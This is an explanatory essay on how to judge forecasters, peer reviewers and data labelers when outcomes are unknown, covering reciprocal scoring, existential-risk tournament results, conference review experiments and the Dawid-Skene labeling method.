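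The ranking of policies could still be right even though the totals were far too low. Later studies supported parts of the ranking, such as the modest effect of banning large gatherings. The forecasters had considered stay-at-home orders the best single policy. Several studies found only weak evidence for them, although the orders in those studies were often less strict.

### When the panel shares a mistake

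A forecaster who thinks the other panel is biased has a reason to misreport her opinion. Suppose she expected 400,000 deaths in 2020 and knew that the other panel would say 280,000. If the prize mattered three times as much to her as the truth, her best report under the formula would be 310,000. In a survey after the policy study, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted sometimes reporting something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at only 15 percent.

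The researchers reply that forecasters with strong track records have little reason to expect bias from one another, because superforecasters have been well calibrated on subjects ranging from elections to pandemics. They also argue that a forecaster can safely use private information, such as an obscure article. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5 percent chance that all of them will miss it. This assumes that the 50 people search independently. If the article is in a language none of them can read, they will probably all miss it.

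The reply also covers only the biases that forecasters suspect in other people. If nobody notices a shared mistake, forecasters can all report their honest beliefs, match the other panel and collect the bonus while being wrong, just as a shared mistake can earn a good proxy score. Larger prizes may encourage more research, but they cannot remove an error present in all the available information. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for using the method on threats to humanity, that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions".

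Reciprocal scoring therefore depends on track records, because the main reason to trust a panel's views on questions that can't resolve is its accuracy on questions that did. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within months, so the method relies on their skill carrying over to questions that take decades.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected evidence on both peer approval and realized outcomes in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. A post Hadshar wrote with the institute lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but it also counts 88 superforecasters on the AI questions, so the two totals are probably swapped.

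*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group (superforecasters or experts), and then joined mixed groups. For questions about years after 2030, they gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Their reciprocal scores depended on those predictions, so someone who thought everyone else was wrong could say so and still score well. The original method did not allow this because it used one number as both the person's own forecast and their prediction of what others would say.

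*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that the median expert saw a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave chances of 9 and 1 percent. Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion, even with prizes for persuasive arguments.

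The participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Hadshar's post gives median forecasts for AI. The top scorers in those forecasts are the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores.

| Group | People | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
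| Top-scoring superforecasters | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 29–30 | 12% | 3% |
| Top-scoring AI experts | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |

These figures are a reason to believe the lower estimates if skill at predicting peers is a sign of good judgment, but that skill may partly reflect familiarity. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

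The pattern could also arise because people assume that others think as they do. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Suppose the median forecast for some risk is 2 percent, and two people whose own estimates are 0.1 and 30 percent each expect others to agree with them. The first will miss the median by about 2 percentage points and the second by 28, so the second will do far worse on a squared-distance score even if both know equally little about the risk. This can explain why people with high estimates scored poorly, but not why the top scorers put extinction risk below the medians of both groups. However, there were only five top-scoring AI experts.

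Reciprocal scores also depend on who takes part. According to figures cited in comments on the institute's announcement, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community with a strong interest in extinction risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. A different set of experts might have had a different median, and the same predictions would then have earned different scores.

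### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute published its analysis that September as *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, with a summary called *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields, although Karger and colleagues had expected in their 2022 plan that superforecasters would win such tournaments. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

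Both groups expected much less AI progress than occurred, but the experts came closer. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
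| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. But rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so together they may provide little more evidence than one would alone.

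The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters' forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide removed from the air was about 30 times too high, and the experts' was almost twice that. In both fields the experts expected faster change, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate, so a different mix of questions could have put either group ahead.

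Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals, but it did not beat the trend formula either. Participants easily outperformed educated members of the public, however, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

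None of this shows that skill at predicting peers is a sign of accuracy. Under the 2022 plan, peer-based measures should earn credibility by reducing noise and bias and by predicting objective results. The institute's summary doesn't compare how well individuals predicted their peers with how accurate they were on the 38 questions. The group results are only indirect evidence, but they are not encouraging. Superforecasters had the better reciprocal scores but were no more accurate overall and were further off on AI.

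The track record did not show whom to believe either. The institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so listening only to the most accurate participants would not have favored either high or low estimates.

A record of 38 questions is short, but it should be long enough to reveal a strong relationship. If the questions measured skill as reliably as the Good Judgment Project's did, a true correlation of 0.3 would have appeared as about 0.24. They probably measured it less reliably, because many were about the same few trends or about events that nearly everyone thought unlikely. A modest relationship could therefore have gone unnoticed.

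### From three years to eighty

Even a strong correlation would not have shown that people who forecast well three years ahead can also forecast well eighty years ahead. In Tetlock's earlier research, accuracy declined fastest among experts committed to one big theory who made five-year forecasts in their own field. The 2022 plan suggests that reciprocal scoring could slow the decline, because forecasters learn within days how well they predicted their peers. The plan acknowledges that nobody yet knows how fast accuracy fades, but in its hypothetical curves, forecasts are most useful 5 to 10 years ahead if it fades quickly and 20 to 40 years ahead if it fades slowly.

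Waiting until 2100 would not settle the dispute about extinction. If AI has not caused human extinction by then, a forecaster who gave extinction a 0.38 percent chance will have given the actual outcome 99.62 percent, and one who said 3 percent will have given it 97 percent. Those probabilities differ by a factor of only 1.03, so the outcome would barely favor the first forecaster. If AI has caused extinction, probably nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

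Such small probabilities can also depend heavily on how people express them. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, estimates of extinction risk in its survey of the public were about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be weaker among tournament participants.

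Early results can still be relevant to a long-run forecast if they test the reasoning behind it. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labor, would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1 percent, compared with their unconditional estimate of 0.225 percent for extinction from AI. The experts' corresponding estimates were 6 and 2 percent. The comparison is inexact because the conditional question covered extinction from any cause. But it suggests that superforecasters who conclude they underestimated AI progress should raise their estimates of risk.

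Even if both groups were certain that such AI would arrive by 2070, the experts' estimate would still be six times the superforecasters'. Much of the dispute seems to be about what would happen after it arrived, which the benchmark questions did not test. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

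### Forecasts about digital minds

Some long-run forecasts may be impossible to score even after the event. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20 percent chance that one will exist by 2030, and 50 percent by 2050. But there is no agreed test for whether a computer has experiences, and the participants expected the public to be divided on the question. If a digital mind appeared in 2030, people might still disagree decades later about whose forecast was right.

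Caviola and Saad also asked participants to predict their peers' answers about when digital minds would arrive, and examined whether the better predictors held different views from the rest. They warn that their group probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds especially likely or important, so a participant could predict the group's answers well while believing that most of them were too high.

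Predicting the group's answers may not even have required expertise. Caviola and Saad cite a larger survey that asked AI researchers and members of the American public when AI systems might develop subjective experience. Both groups gave 2050 as the median year by which there would be a 50% chance of this, so someone who knew only the public's median could have predicted the researchers' exactly.

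## Does peer review find the people who judge research well?

Journals and conferences decide which papers to publish by asking other researchers to judge them. An editor sends each paper to a few referees, who recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it, and then decides how much to trust each referee. The editor can see a referee's publication record, a form of peer endorsement, long before anyone knows how the paper will turn out. Most researchers measure how a paper turned out by counting its citations, the later papers that refer to it.

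### Well-published referees

In *What Do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2020) matched submissions to four leading economics journals with their later citations. Referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations, and editors followed them closely. Editors gave significantly more weight to the opinions of highly published referees, even though those referees predicted citations no better than others.

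A favorable recommendation can also cause citations by getting a paper into a widely read journal, and Card and DellaVigna's model allows for this. They compared groups of referees, so some individuals may still be much better judges than others. Their result means only that an editor can't find those people by counting publications, much as fame was a poor guide to accuracy among experts outside publishing.

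The editors' mistake may have reduced accuracy only slightly. If two referees are equally accurate and make independent errors, giving one twice the weight of the other increases the variance of the combined error by only about 11 percent compared with equal weights. The loss of accuracy would be larger if the less-published referee were the better judge. Editors may also have valued something citations don't measure, such as an eye for technical errors.

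Andina-Díaz, García-Martínez and Glynia (2024), in *Rejected*, argue that a good reputation can give a referee a reason to be less honest. In their model, skilled referees are always right about a paper, so one visible mistake exposes a referee as unskilled. Further scrutiny reveals whether the paper was good if the editor asks for revisions, but not if the editor rejects it. An unskilled referee can therefore protect their reputation by recommending rejection, and is more tempted to do so the better that reputation is.

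Skilled referees are honest in the model, and the most admired referees are usually skilled. The model therefore suggests that as reputation rises, negative recommendations should first become more common and then less common. Andina-Díaz and colleagues found this pattern in Card and DellaVigna's data, which cover nearly 30,000 submissions from 2003 to 2013. Negative recommendations were most common among referees with three or four prominent publications in the previous five years. Editors may also send different papers to referees at different stages of their careers, which could produce a similar pattern. But referees have some power to hide their own mistakes, like courtroom judges who never learn what a jailed defendant would have done.

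### Reviews of reviews

An editor can also judge referees by reading their reviews. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 60 percent of the 30 research funders in one survey routinely rated every review. To find out how reliable such ratings are, Goldberg and colleagues asked participants in NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, to rate reviews from 1 to 7. The 7,740 raters included the papers' authors, the papers' other reviewers, the meta-reviewers who supervised the process, and outsiders with relevant expertise.

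In a randomized experiment, researchers padded ten reviews without adding anything useful, for example by repeating the summary or copying in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 outside raters to read either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews received an average rating of 4.29, compared with 3.73 for the originals. Raters gave the padded reviews especially high marks for covering everything a review should. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project also seemed to like long explanations when they rated one another's, but this experiment shows that length by itself can raise a rating.

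Authors had a much stronger bias toward reviews that favored their papers. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of ratings, each pair being an author's ratings of two reviews of their paper, one recommending acceptance and one rejection. The reviews were similar in length, and other people had rated them within a point of each other. Authors rated the favorable review 1.4 points higher on average. People who hadn't written the paper showed no strong preference for favorable reviews.

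When two people rated the same two reviews and each had a preference, they disagreed about which was better around 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random ratings. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that separates a review's quality from the rater's generosity and personal reaction. They estimated that quality that raters agree on accounts for only about a third of the variation in non-authors' ratings. The share for paper scores at NeurIPS 2014 was about 46 percent. Averaging eight non-authors' ratings would raise the one third to about 80 percent but would not remove a preference for long reviews, because the raters share it.

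Goldberg and colleagues describe an older study of a medical journal in which researchers wrote a fake manuscript with known flaws, collected reviews of it, and asked editors to rate the reviews. The editors gave somewhat higher ratings to reviewers who had found more of the flaws. This suggests that editors' ratings contain some real information, but the study provides little evidence about who can recognize an important new idea.

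*Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) found that published papers with more demanding and higher-quality reviews tended to receive more citations later. Good reviewers may have improved the papers, or they may have worked harder on papers that already looked important.

Rewarding referees for high ratings would give them a reason to seek good ratings instead of writing good reviews. *Position* (2026), which proposes a system of credits for reviewers, warns that authors' ratings mostly reflect the criticisms and scores they received. Hiding the criticisms from authors until they rate the review might not help, because reviewers could write vague summaries or exaggerate a paper's strengths. Goldberg and colleagues' participants had nothing to gain from dishonest ratings, so the study can't show how much worse the problem would become with rewards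 at stake.

### Harsh judges and hidden names

A referee's track record would be better evidence than a rating of one review, but compiling one requires linking the referee's judgments across many papers. At ICLR, another machine learning conference, reviews are public, but the platform gives reviewers a new alias for every paper. Outsiders can therefore study the scores but can't tell whether a particular reviewer is usually right, or even unusually harsh.

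*Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) analyzed 239,521 signed ratings by 12,649 experts on H1 Connect, a service that recommends published biomedical papers. Differences in the judges' harshness explained 26 percent of the variation in ratings, while differences between the papers explained 18 percent. Most papers had only one rating, and the scale runs only from "good" to "exceptional", which leaves out the bad papers that judges would find easiest to tell apart from the rest. Even so, a paper's rating on this service depended heavily on who rated it.

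An organizer who knows the judges' identities can correct for severity by comparing each score with that judge's average. This correction doesn't show who has good judgment, since a harsh judge and a lenient one may rank the same papers identically.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014, program chairs Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, an experiment they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

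| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had accepted at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Both committees rejected most papers, so the overall rate of disagreement is low. But each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2014 figure is uncertain because it rests on few accepted papers. The 2021 experiment is more precise and shows little change after a fivefold increase in submissions. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise in ICLR's scores without duplicating any papers, and a simulation with three reviewers per paper reproduced the 2021 rate of disagreement.

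The committees agreed least about the best work. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. In another 24 cases, one committee unanimously accepted a paper that the other unanimously rejected.

This noise makes it hard to judge referees by how well they agree with colleagues on the same paper. A referee who is outvoted two to one might have been in the majority on the other committee. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) found that the correlation between two reviewers' scores at ICLR 2023 ranged from 0.24 among reviewers with little confidence to 0.49 among the most confident. Only 10 percent of reviewers claimed the highest level of confidence.

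More agreement wouldn't necessarily mean better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They see some value in inconsistent mistakes, because a committee that always makes the same mistake will always reject the same kind of paper.

### Review scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citation counts. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average review scores and citations on a logarithmic scale was only 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. Proxy scores and reasoning tests had a similar limitation when used to assess forecasters.

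Cortes and Lawrence may be too hard on the reviewers. The conference accepted papers largely on their scores, so the accepted papers all had fairly high scores. Such a narrow range tends to weaken correlations, so the relationship across all submissions could be stronger than either correlation suggests. But the most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones, so the reviewers did miss some very influential work.

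Two other questions on the review form predicted citations better than the main score did. Reviewers' answers about whether a paper could have a major impact correlated at 0.16 with accepted papers' citations, and their confidence in their own reviews correlated at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and papers easier to cite. If so, confidence partly reflects how clearly the paper is written, and choosing reviewers by it would be misleading.

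Studies of research grants have the same gap, because funders can observe results only from the projects they funded. Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a study of 6,873 heart, lung and blood research grants. In pairs of grants where only one later produced a top-tenth paper, reviewers had ranked that grant higher only 52 percent of the time. All these grants had scored well enough to be funded, so this figure may also understate how well reviewers can tell proposals apart.

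Wang avoided part of this problem by studying 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. He was interested in "golden tickets", which let one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of a panel would reject. Supporters think a lone enthusiast may see something the average score doesn't reflect. Wang looked for papers whose highest score was far above the second-highest, after adjusting for the panel's average and size. He compared them with the papers that had the best average scores.

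Wang gave each method a number of extra places equal to a tenth of that year's accepted papers. The papers with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than the lone enthusiasts' favorites, with an uncertainty range of 4.35 to 11.09. The favorites did about as well as papers chosen by lottery. Some enthusiasts may still have excellent judgment, but Wang could not identify them because he could not link a reviewer's scores across papers. A golden ticket might work better if funders gave it only to reviewers whose earlier favorites had done well. Wang's results cover only the roughly 70 percent of rejected papers for which he could find later citations.

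### Authors as judges of their own papers

Authors were poor judges of reviews when they had a stake in the verdict, but they may know more than reviewers about which of their own papers are best. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina et al., 2025) tested this at ICML 2023, another large machine learning conference. Just after the submission deadline, 1,342 authors with several submissions ranked them by quality. Authors who rank their papers have to put one last, so they can't claim that all of them are excellent, as they could with absolute judgments. For example, authors surveyed at NeurIPS 2021 typically gave their papers a 70 percent chance of acceptance when the true rate was about 26 percent.

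Su and colleagues counted citations over 16 months and compared each author's top-ranked and bottom-ranked papers. They then did the same with review scores.

| Average citations | Accepted, top | Accepted, bottom | Rejected, top | Rejected, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| By the final review score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Authors' favorite papers received about twice as many citations as their least favorite papers, whether or not ICML had accepted them. The citation gaps between papers with high and low review scores were smaller and not statistically significant. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were at least one author's top-ranked paper, and 14 had the highest initial review score among an author's papers.

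For accepted papers, however, the comparison depends heavily on a single paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first and its reviewers scored it below the authors' other submissions. With 280 authors in the comparison, that paper adds about 3.5 citations to the average for the authors' favorites and 3.5 to the average for the papers that reviewers liked least. If nobody had cited it, the gap would have been about 10 citations for the authors' rankings and about 11 for the review scores, so the reviewers would have done slightly better. (If more than one of its authors took part, the paper affected the averages even more.)

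The evidence from rejected papers is stronger, because the authors' rankings separated them clearly and the review scores barely did. But typical papers differed much less than the averages suggest. The median rejected favorite had 3 citations, and the median paper at the bottom of an author's list had 2.

Authors can also increase citations to their favorite papers by promoting them or citing them more in later work. Su and colleagues found the same pattern after removing self-citations, and authors had posted their favorite and least favorite papers online at about the same time. Promotion is harder to rule out. Some authors also had an early hint of how people would respond, because more than a quarter of the papers were online before the submission deadline.

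A conference can use these rankings to adjust noisy review scores. Suppose an author ranks three papers A, B and C, from best to worst, and reviewers give them 6, 4 and 5. The scores for B and C contradict the author's order, so a method called the Isotonic Mechanism replaces both with their average, 4.5. If the scores already match the author's order, it leaves them alone. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) found that the adjusted scores were closer than the raw ones to the score a paper would be expected to get from reviewers. The adjusted scores are therefore a better estimate of peer approval, but not necessarily of the paper's merit.

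The researchers recommended cautious uses, such as finding an extra reviewer when the adjusted and raw scores differ widely. The organizers of ICML 2026 planned to use authors' rankings in the conference's formal decisions for the first time. The 2023 authors had little reason to misreport their opinions, but an author might be tempted to rank a borderline paper first when acceptance is at stake. Su and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that honest ranking is the best strategy under certain conditions.

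### Citations as delayed peer approval

Citations come from other researchers, so all of these studies test one kind of peer opinion against another. A referee who predicts citations well predicts what colleagues will find useful, fashionable or worth arguing with. This is close to the skill that reciprocal scoring rewards, and someone could have it without being good at spotting false results.

Citations have some advantages over a referee's first impression. They come from many people over several years, including some who have tried to use the work. If a method fails whenever anyone applies it, researchers will probably stop citing it, except as a warning. But citations also depend on how famous the authors are and how many people work in the field. Card and DellaVigna found that papers by highly published authors received more citations than other papers that referees had recommended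 equally favorably. Referees may have held famous authors to a higher standard, or readers may have cited famous names more readily. The referees were unfair in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

*Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) found that citations soon after publication predict later citations better than the journal or conference does, and it suggests using early citations to help identify good papers. Early citations may reflect quality that reviewers missed, but people also find papers through other papers' reference lists, so a lucky start could by itself bring more citations. Early luck spread in a similar way in the simulated group of scientists who followed the colleagues with the best records.

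*Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found only a weak overlap between the factors that influence review scores and those that influence citations, and concluded that neither is a definitive measure of quality. A referee whose scores don't predict citations may therefore be a poor judge, or may be judging something other than what influences citations. Cortes and Lawrence note that the NeurIPS form had separate questions about impact and quality, so reviewers who gave a high score to a sound but unexciting paper were following their instructions.

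### Replication as an outcome

Replication is closer to a realized outcome. A second team repeats a study with new data and sees whether it gets the same result. A journal could ask referees for the probability that a paper's main finding will replicate, arrange replications for a random sample of submissions, and calculate each referee's Brier score. The sample would have to include rejected papers, because otherwise referees could still hide their mistakes by recommending rejection.

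Replications can be wrong too. Suppose a replication has a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of detecting one that doesn't exist. A failed replication is then 9.5 times as likely if the effect doesn't exist as if it does, which is strong evidence against the effect but not proof. Even a referee who was certain that the effect was real should give the replication only a 90 percent chance of success.

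The larger obstacle is the number of replications needed to compare individuals, since a ten-point difference between two people's forecasts can take about 230 results to show up reliably. Most NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 had four papers each, so comparing two of them at that rate would take more than 50 years, even if somebody replicated every paper. An organizer could compare them sooner by asking them to forecast a large set of replications, as in a forecasting tournament, and could then choose the best forecasters as referees. But this assumes that people who are good at forecasting replications are also good at reviewing papers.

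Replication also tests only whether a finding is reliable. A trivial result can replicate, and many theoretical papers contain no experiment to repeat. Referees whose judgments closely match replication results might still overlook the papers that change a field. Cortes and Lawrence suggest having referees score rigor, clarity, originality and significance separately. An editor could then check the rigor scores against replications and the significance scores against citations, and might find that different referees are good at each.

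## How do labeling platforms find reliable labelers?

Labeling platforms have much more evidence about each judge than an editor does. A conference reviewer may judge only four papers a year, but someone who labels photos or comments online can judge hundreds of items in a day, and several other people often label the same items. To find reliable labelers, platforms mainly use each labeler's approval rate from past clients, results on items with known answers, and agreement with other labelers.

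### Approval rates

On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, clients either approve a piece of work or reject it and withhold the pay. Other clients can restrict their tasks to workers with a high approval rate, usually at least 95 percent. The rate is a form of peer endorsement because it is based on clients' opinions of the work, and clients seldom know the right answers themselves.

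Approval rates were once quite informative. An early experiment compared 458 workers with rates above 95 percent to 236 workers with lower rates. Most of them answered a survey containing three attention checks, which anyone who read carefully would pass. One check asked whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television, and 0.4 percent of the high-rated workers said yes, compared with 16.4 percent of the low-rated ones. At least one check was failed by 2.6 percent of the high-rated workers and 33.9 percent of the low-rated ones.

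Approval rates later became much less useful because clients hardly ever reject anything. Researchers rejected 0.5 percent of the 40 million pieces of work they commissioned through one intermediary company, although 8 to 12 percent of survey responses are typically careless. If 10 percent of the work was poor and clients rejected only poor work, they rejected about one poor piece in 20. Somebody who never did a task properly could then expect an approval rate of about 95 percent, which is just enough to qualify. *A panel for lemons?* (2019), which collected data from 1,875 workers, describes this generosity as a positivity bias that makes the reputation system less informative. The generosity is understandable because checking work takes time, many ethics boards forbid researchers to withhold pay, and a rejection may punish someone who was trying.

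The intermediary company let researchers report bad work without taking away the worker's pay, by excluding the worker from their future studies. It combined these exclusions with its own tests and location checks to sort workers into approved and blocked groups. In a later study that asked 900 workers how much they would pay for a soda, 3 percent of the approved group answered more than $20, compared with 36 percent of the blocked group and 19 percent of workers who had met only the usual approval-rate requirement. Researchers may well know who does bad work and be more willing to report it when the worker keeps their pay, but the company's own tests may also explain much of the difference.

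### The Dawid-Skene method

A platform that has several people label each item can compare their answers. Taking the majority's answer is simplest, but it counts a careless labeler as much as a careful one. To give better labelers more weight, the platform needs their error rates, which it could calculate if it knew the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both the error rates and the right answers when neither is known. They were studying errors in patient records, but the labeling platform Toloka now includes the method in its software.

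In a simplified version for yes-or-no questions, the organizer

1. takes the majority's answer to each item as a first guess;
2. estimates each labeler's accuracy by how often they match those answers;
3. works out the answers again, giving more weight to the labelers who seem more accurate;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

The weights come from the same reasoning as Goldman's argument about experts who agree. If a labeler is right a fraction a of the time, their answer multiplies the odds in its favor by a/(1 − a). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each labeler gets a vote of size

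log(a ÷ (1 − a))

A labeler with 90 percent accuracy has a weight of 2.20, and one with 60 percent accuracy has a weight of 0.41. Three of the weaker labelers have a combined weight of 1.22. If all three say no and the stronger labeler says yes, the answer has about a 73 percent chance of being yes, assuming yes and no were equally likely beforehand. A labeler who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and one who is right 30 percent of the time has a negative weight, so their yes counts as evidence for no.

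Suppose five people label ten photos according to whether they show a bicycle. The organizer can't see the second column of this table.

| Labeler | Photos labeled wrongly | Accuracy, first estimate | Weight | Accuracy, second estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 1 | 80% | 1.39 | 90% | 2.20 |
| Quinn | 4 | 80% | 1.39 | 90% | 2.20 |
| Rosa | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 70% | 0.85 | 60% | 0.41 |
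| Sam | 4, 5, 6, 10 | 70% | 0.85 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Tom | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.85 | 60% | 0.41 |

The majority is right about the first nine photos and wrong about photo 10, where Rosa, Sam and Tom outvote Priya and Quinn. Priya and Quinn each lose a point for their correct answer, but they still match the majority slightly more often than the others do. When the organizer applies the first set of weights, they win photo 10 by 2.77 to 2.54, and no other answer changes. The corrected answer raises their estimated accuracy to 90 percent and lowers everyone else's to 60. In the next round they win photo 10 by 4.39 to 1.22, and the procedure stops with all ten photos labeled correctly.

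The full method keeps probabilities instead of firm answers, so after the first round it would rate Priya and Quinn's label for photo 10 as only slightly more likely to be right. It also estimates separate error rates for each possible true answer. In *Generative Models for Learning from Crowds* (2017), the probability that an item's true answer is t is proportional to the share of items whose answer is t, multiplied by each labeler's chance of giving the label they gave if t were true.

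Measuring error rates separately for each type of item matters when a labeler favors one label. Suppose a moderator flags 95 percent of abusive comments but also 40 percent of harmless ones. Her flag raises the odds that a comment is abusive by a factor of only 2.4 (0.95 ÷ 0.40), while the odds that a comment is harmless rise by a factor of 12 (0.60 ÷ 0.05) when she does not flag it.

### When labelers misread the instructions

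Like Liu and Chen's surrogate scores, the method assumes that people make their mistakes independently, and it can fail badly when they don't.

Suppose four labelers are told to flag insults aimed at people in a set of 100 comments. Three of them think this includes insults aimed at companies, which appear in 20 of the comments. The fourth, Nadia, understands the instructions correctly. Each labeler makes five careless mistakes among the other 80 comments, never on the same comment as another labeler.

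| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three who misread | 75% | 95% | 2.94 |
| Nadia | 95% | 75% | 1.10 |

The method swaps Nadia's accuracy with that of the other three labelers. The majority is wrong about all 20 insults to companies, so Nadia appears to have made 20 extra mistakes. Repeating the steps doesn't change this, because the other three now outvote her by 8.83 to 1.10.

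This kind of mistake does happen. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared experts, students, crowdworkers and a language model on a task that involves identifying what a text expresses an opinion about and whether that opinion is favorable. The researchers found systematic misinterpretations and concluded that parts of their instructions were still ambiguous. Most of the students and crowdworkers had little or no labeling experience, so they had little besides the instructions to guide them.

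### Known-answer items

A few comments with known answers can show that Nadia is the most reliable labeler. Suppose the organizer adds ten comments whose correct answers are certain, four of which insult companies. Nadia makes one careless mistake and gets nine right, while the other three labelers get six right each. If the organizer sets the weights from these ten comments alone, Nadia's weight is 2.20 and the other three weights total 1.22, so her label is chosen in every disagreement. The final labels are then right on 95 of the 100 original comments instead of 80.

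The organizer has to use the ten known answers to set the starting error rates or give those answers extra weight. Adding the ten comments to the pool and running the method as before would lower the three labelers' estimated accuracy only from 95 to about 92 percent, because the 100 other comments would outweigh the ten. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 labels from people to set the starting error rates of two language models that labeled comments in software code. With only two labelers, there is no majority to start from when they disagree.

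The test items also have to include the kind of comment that some labelers get wrong. If none of the ten comments had insulted a company, all four labelers would have looked equally good. Ten comments picked at random from a pool like this one would include no such insult about 11 percent of the time.

Labelers can also learn to recognize the tests. Researchers reused the same attention checks on Mechanical Turk for years, and experienced workers learned to pass them. A labeler who can spot the test items can answer those carefully and rush through the rest.

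Easy check questions catch only the worst labelers. In the early experiment on approval rates, 97.4 percent of the high-rated workers passed every check, so the checks could not show which of them were better. High-rated workers who received the checks also gave no better answers than high-rated workers who didn't.

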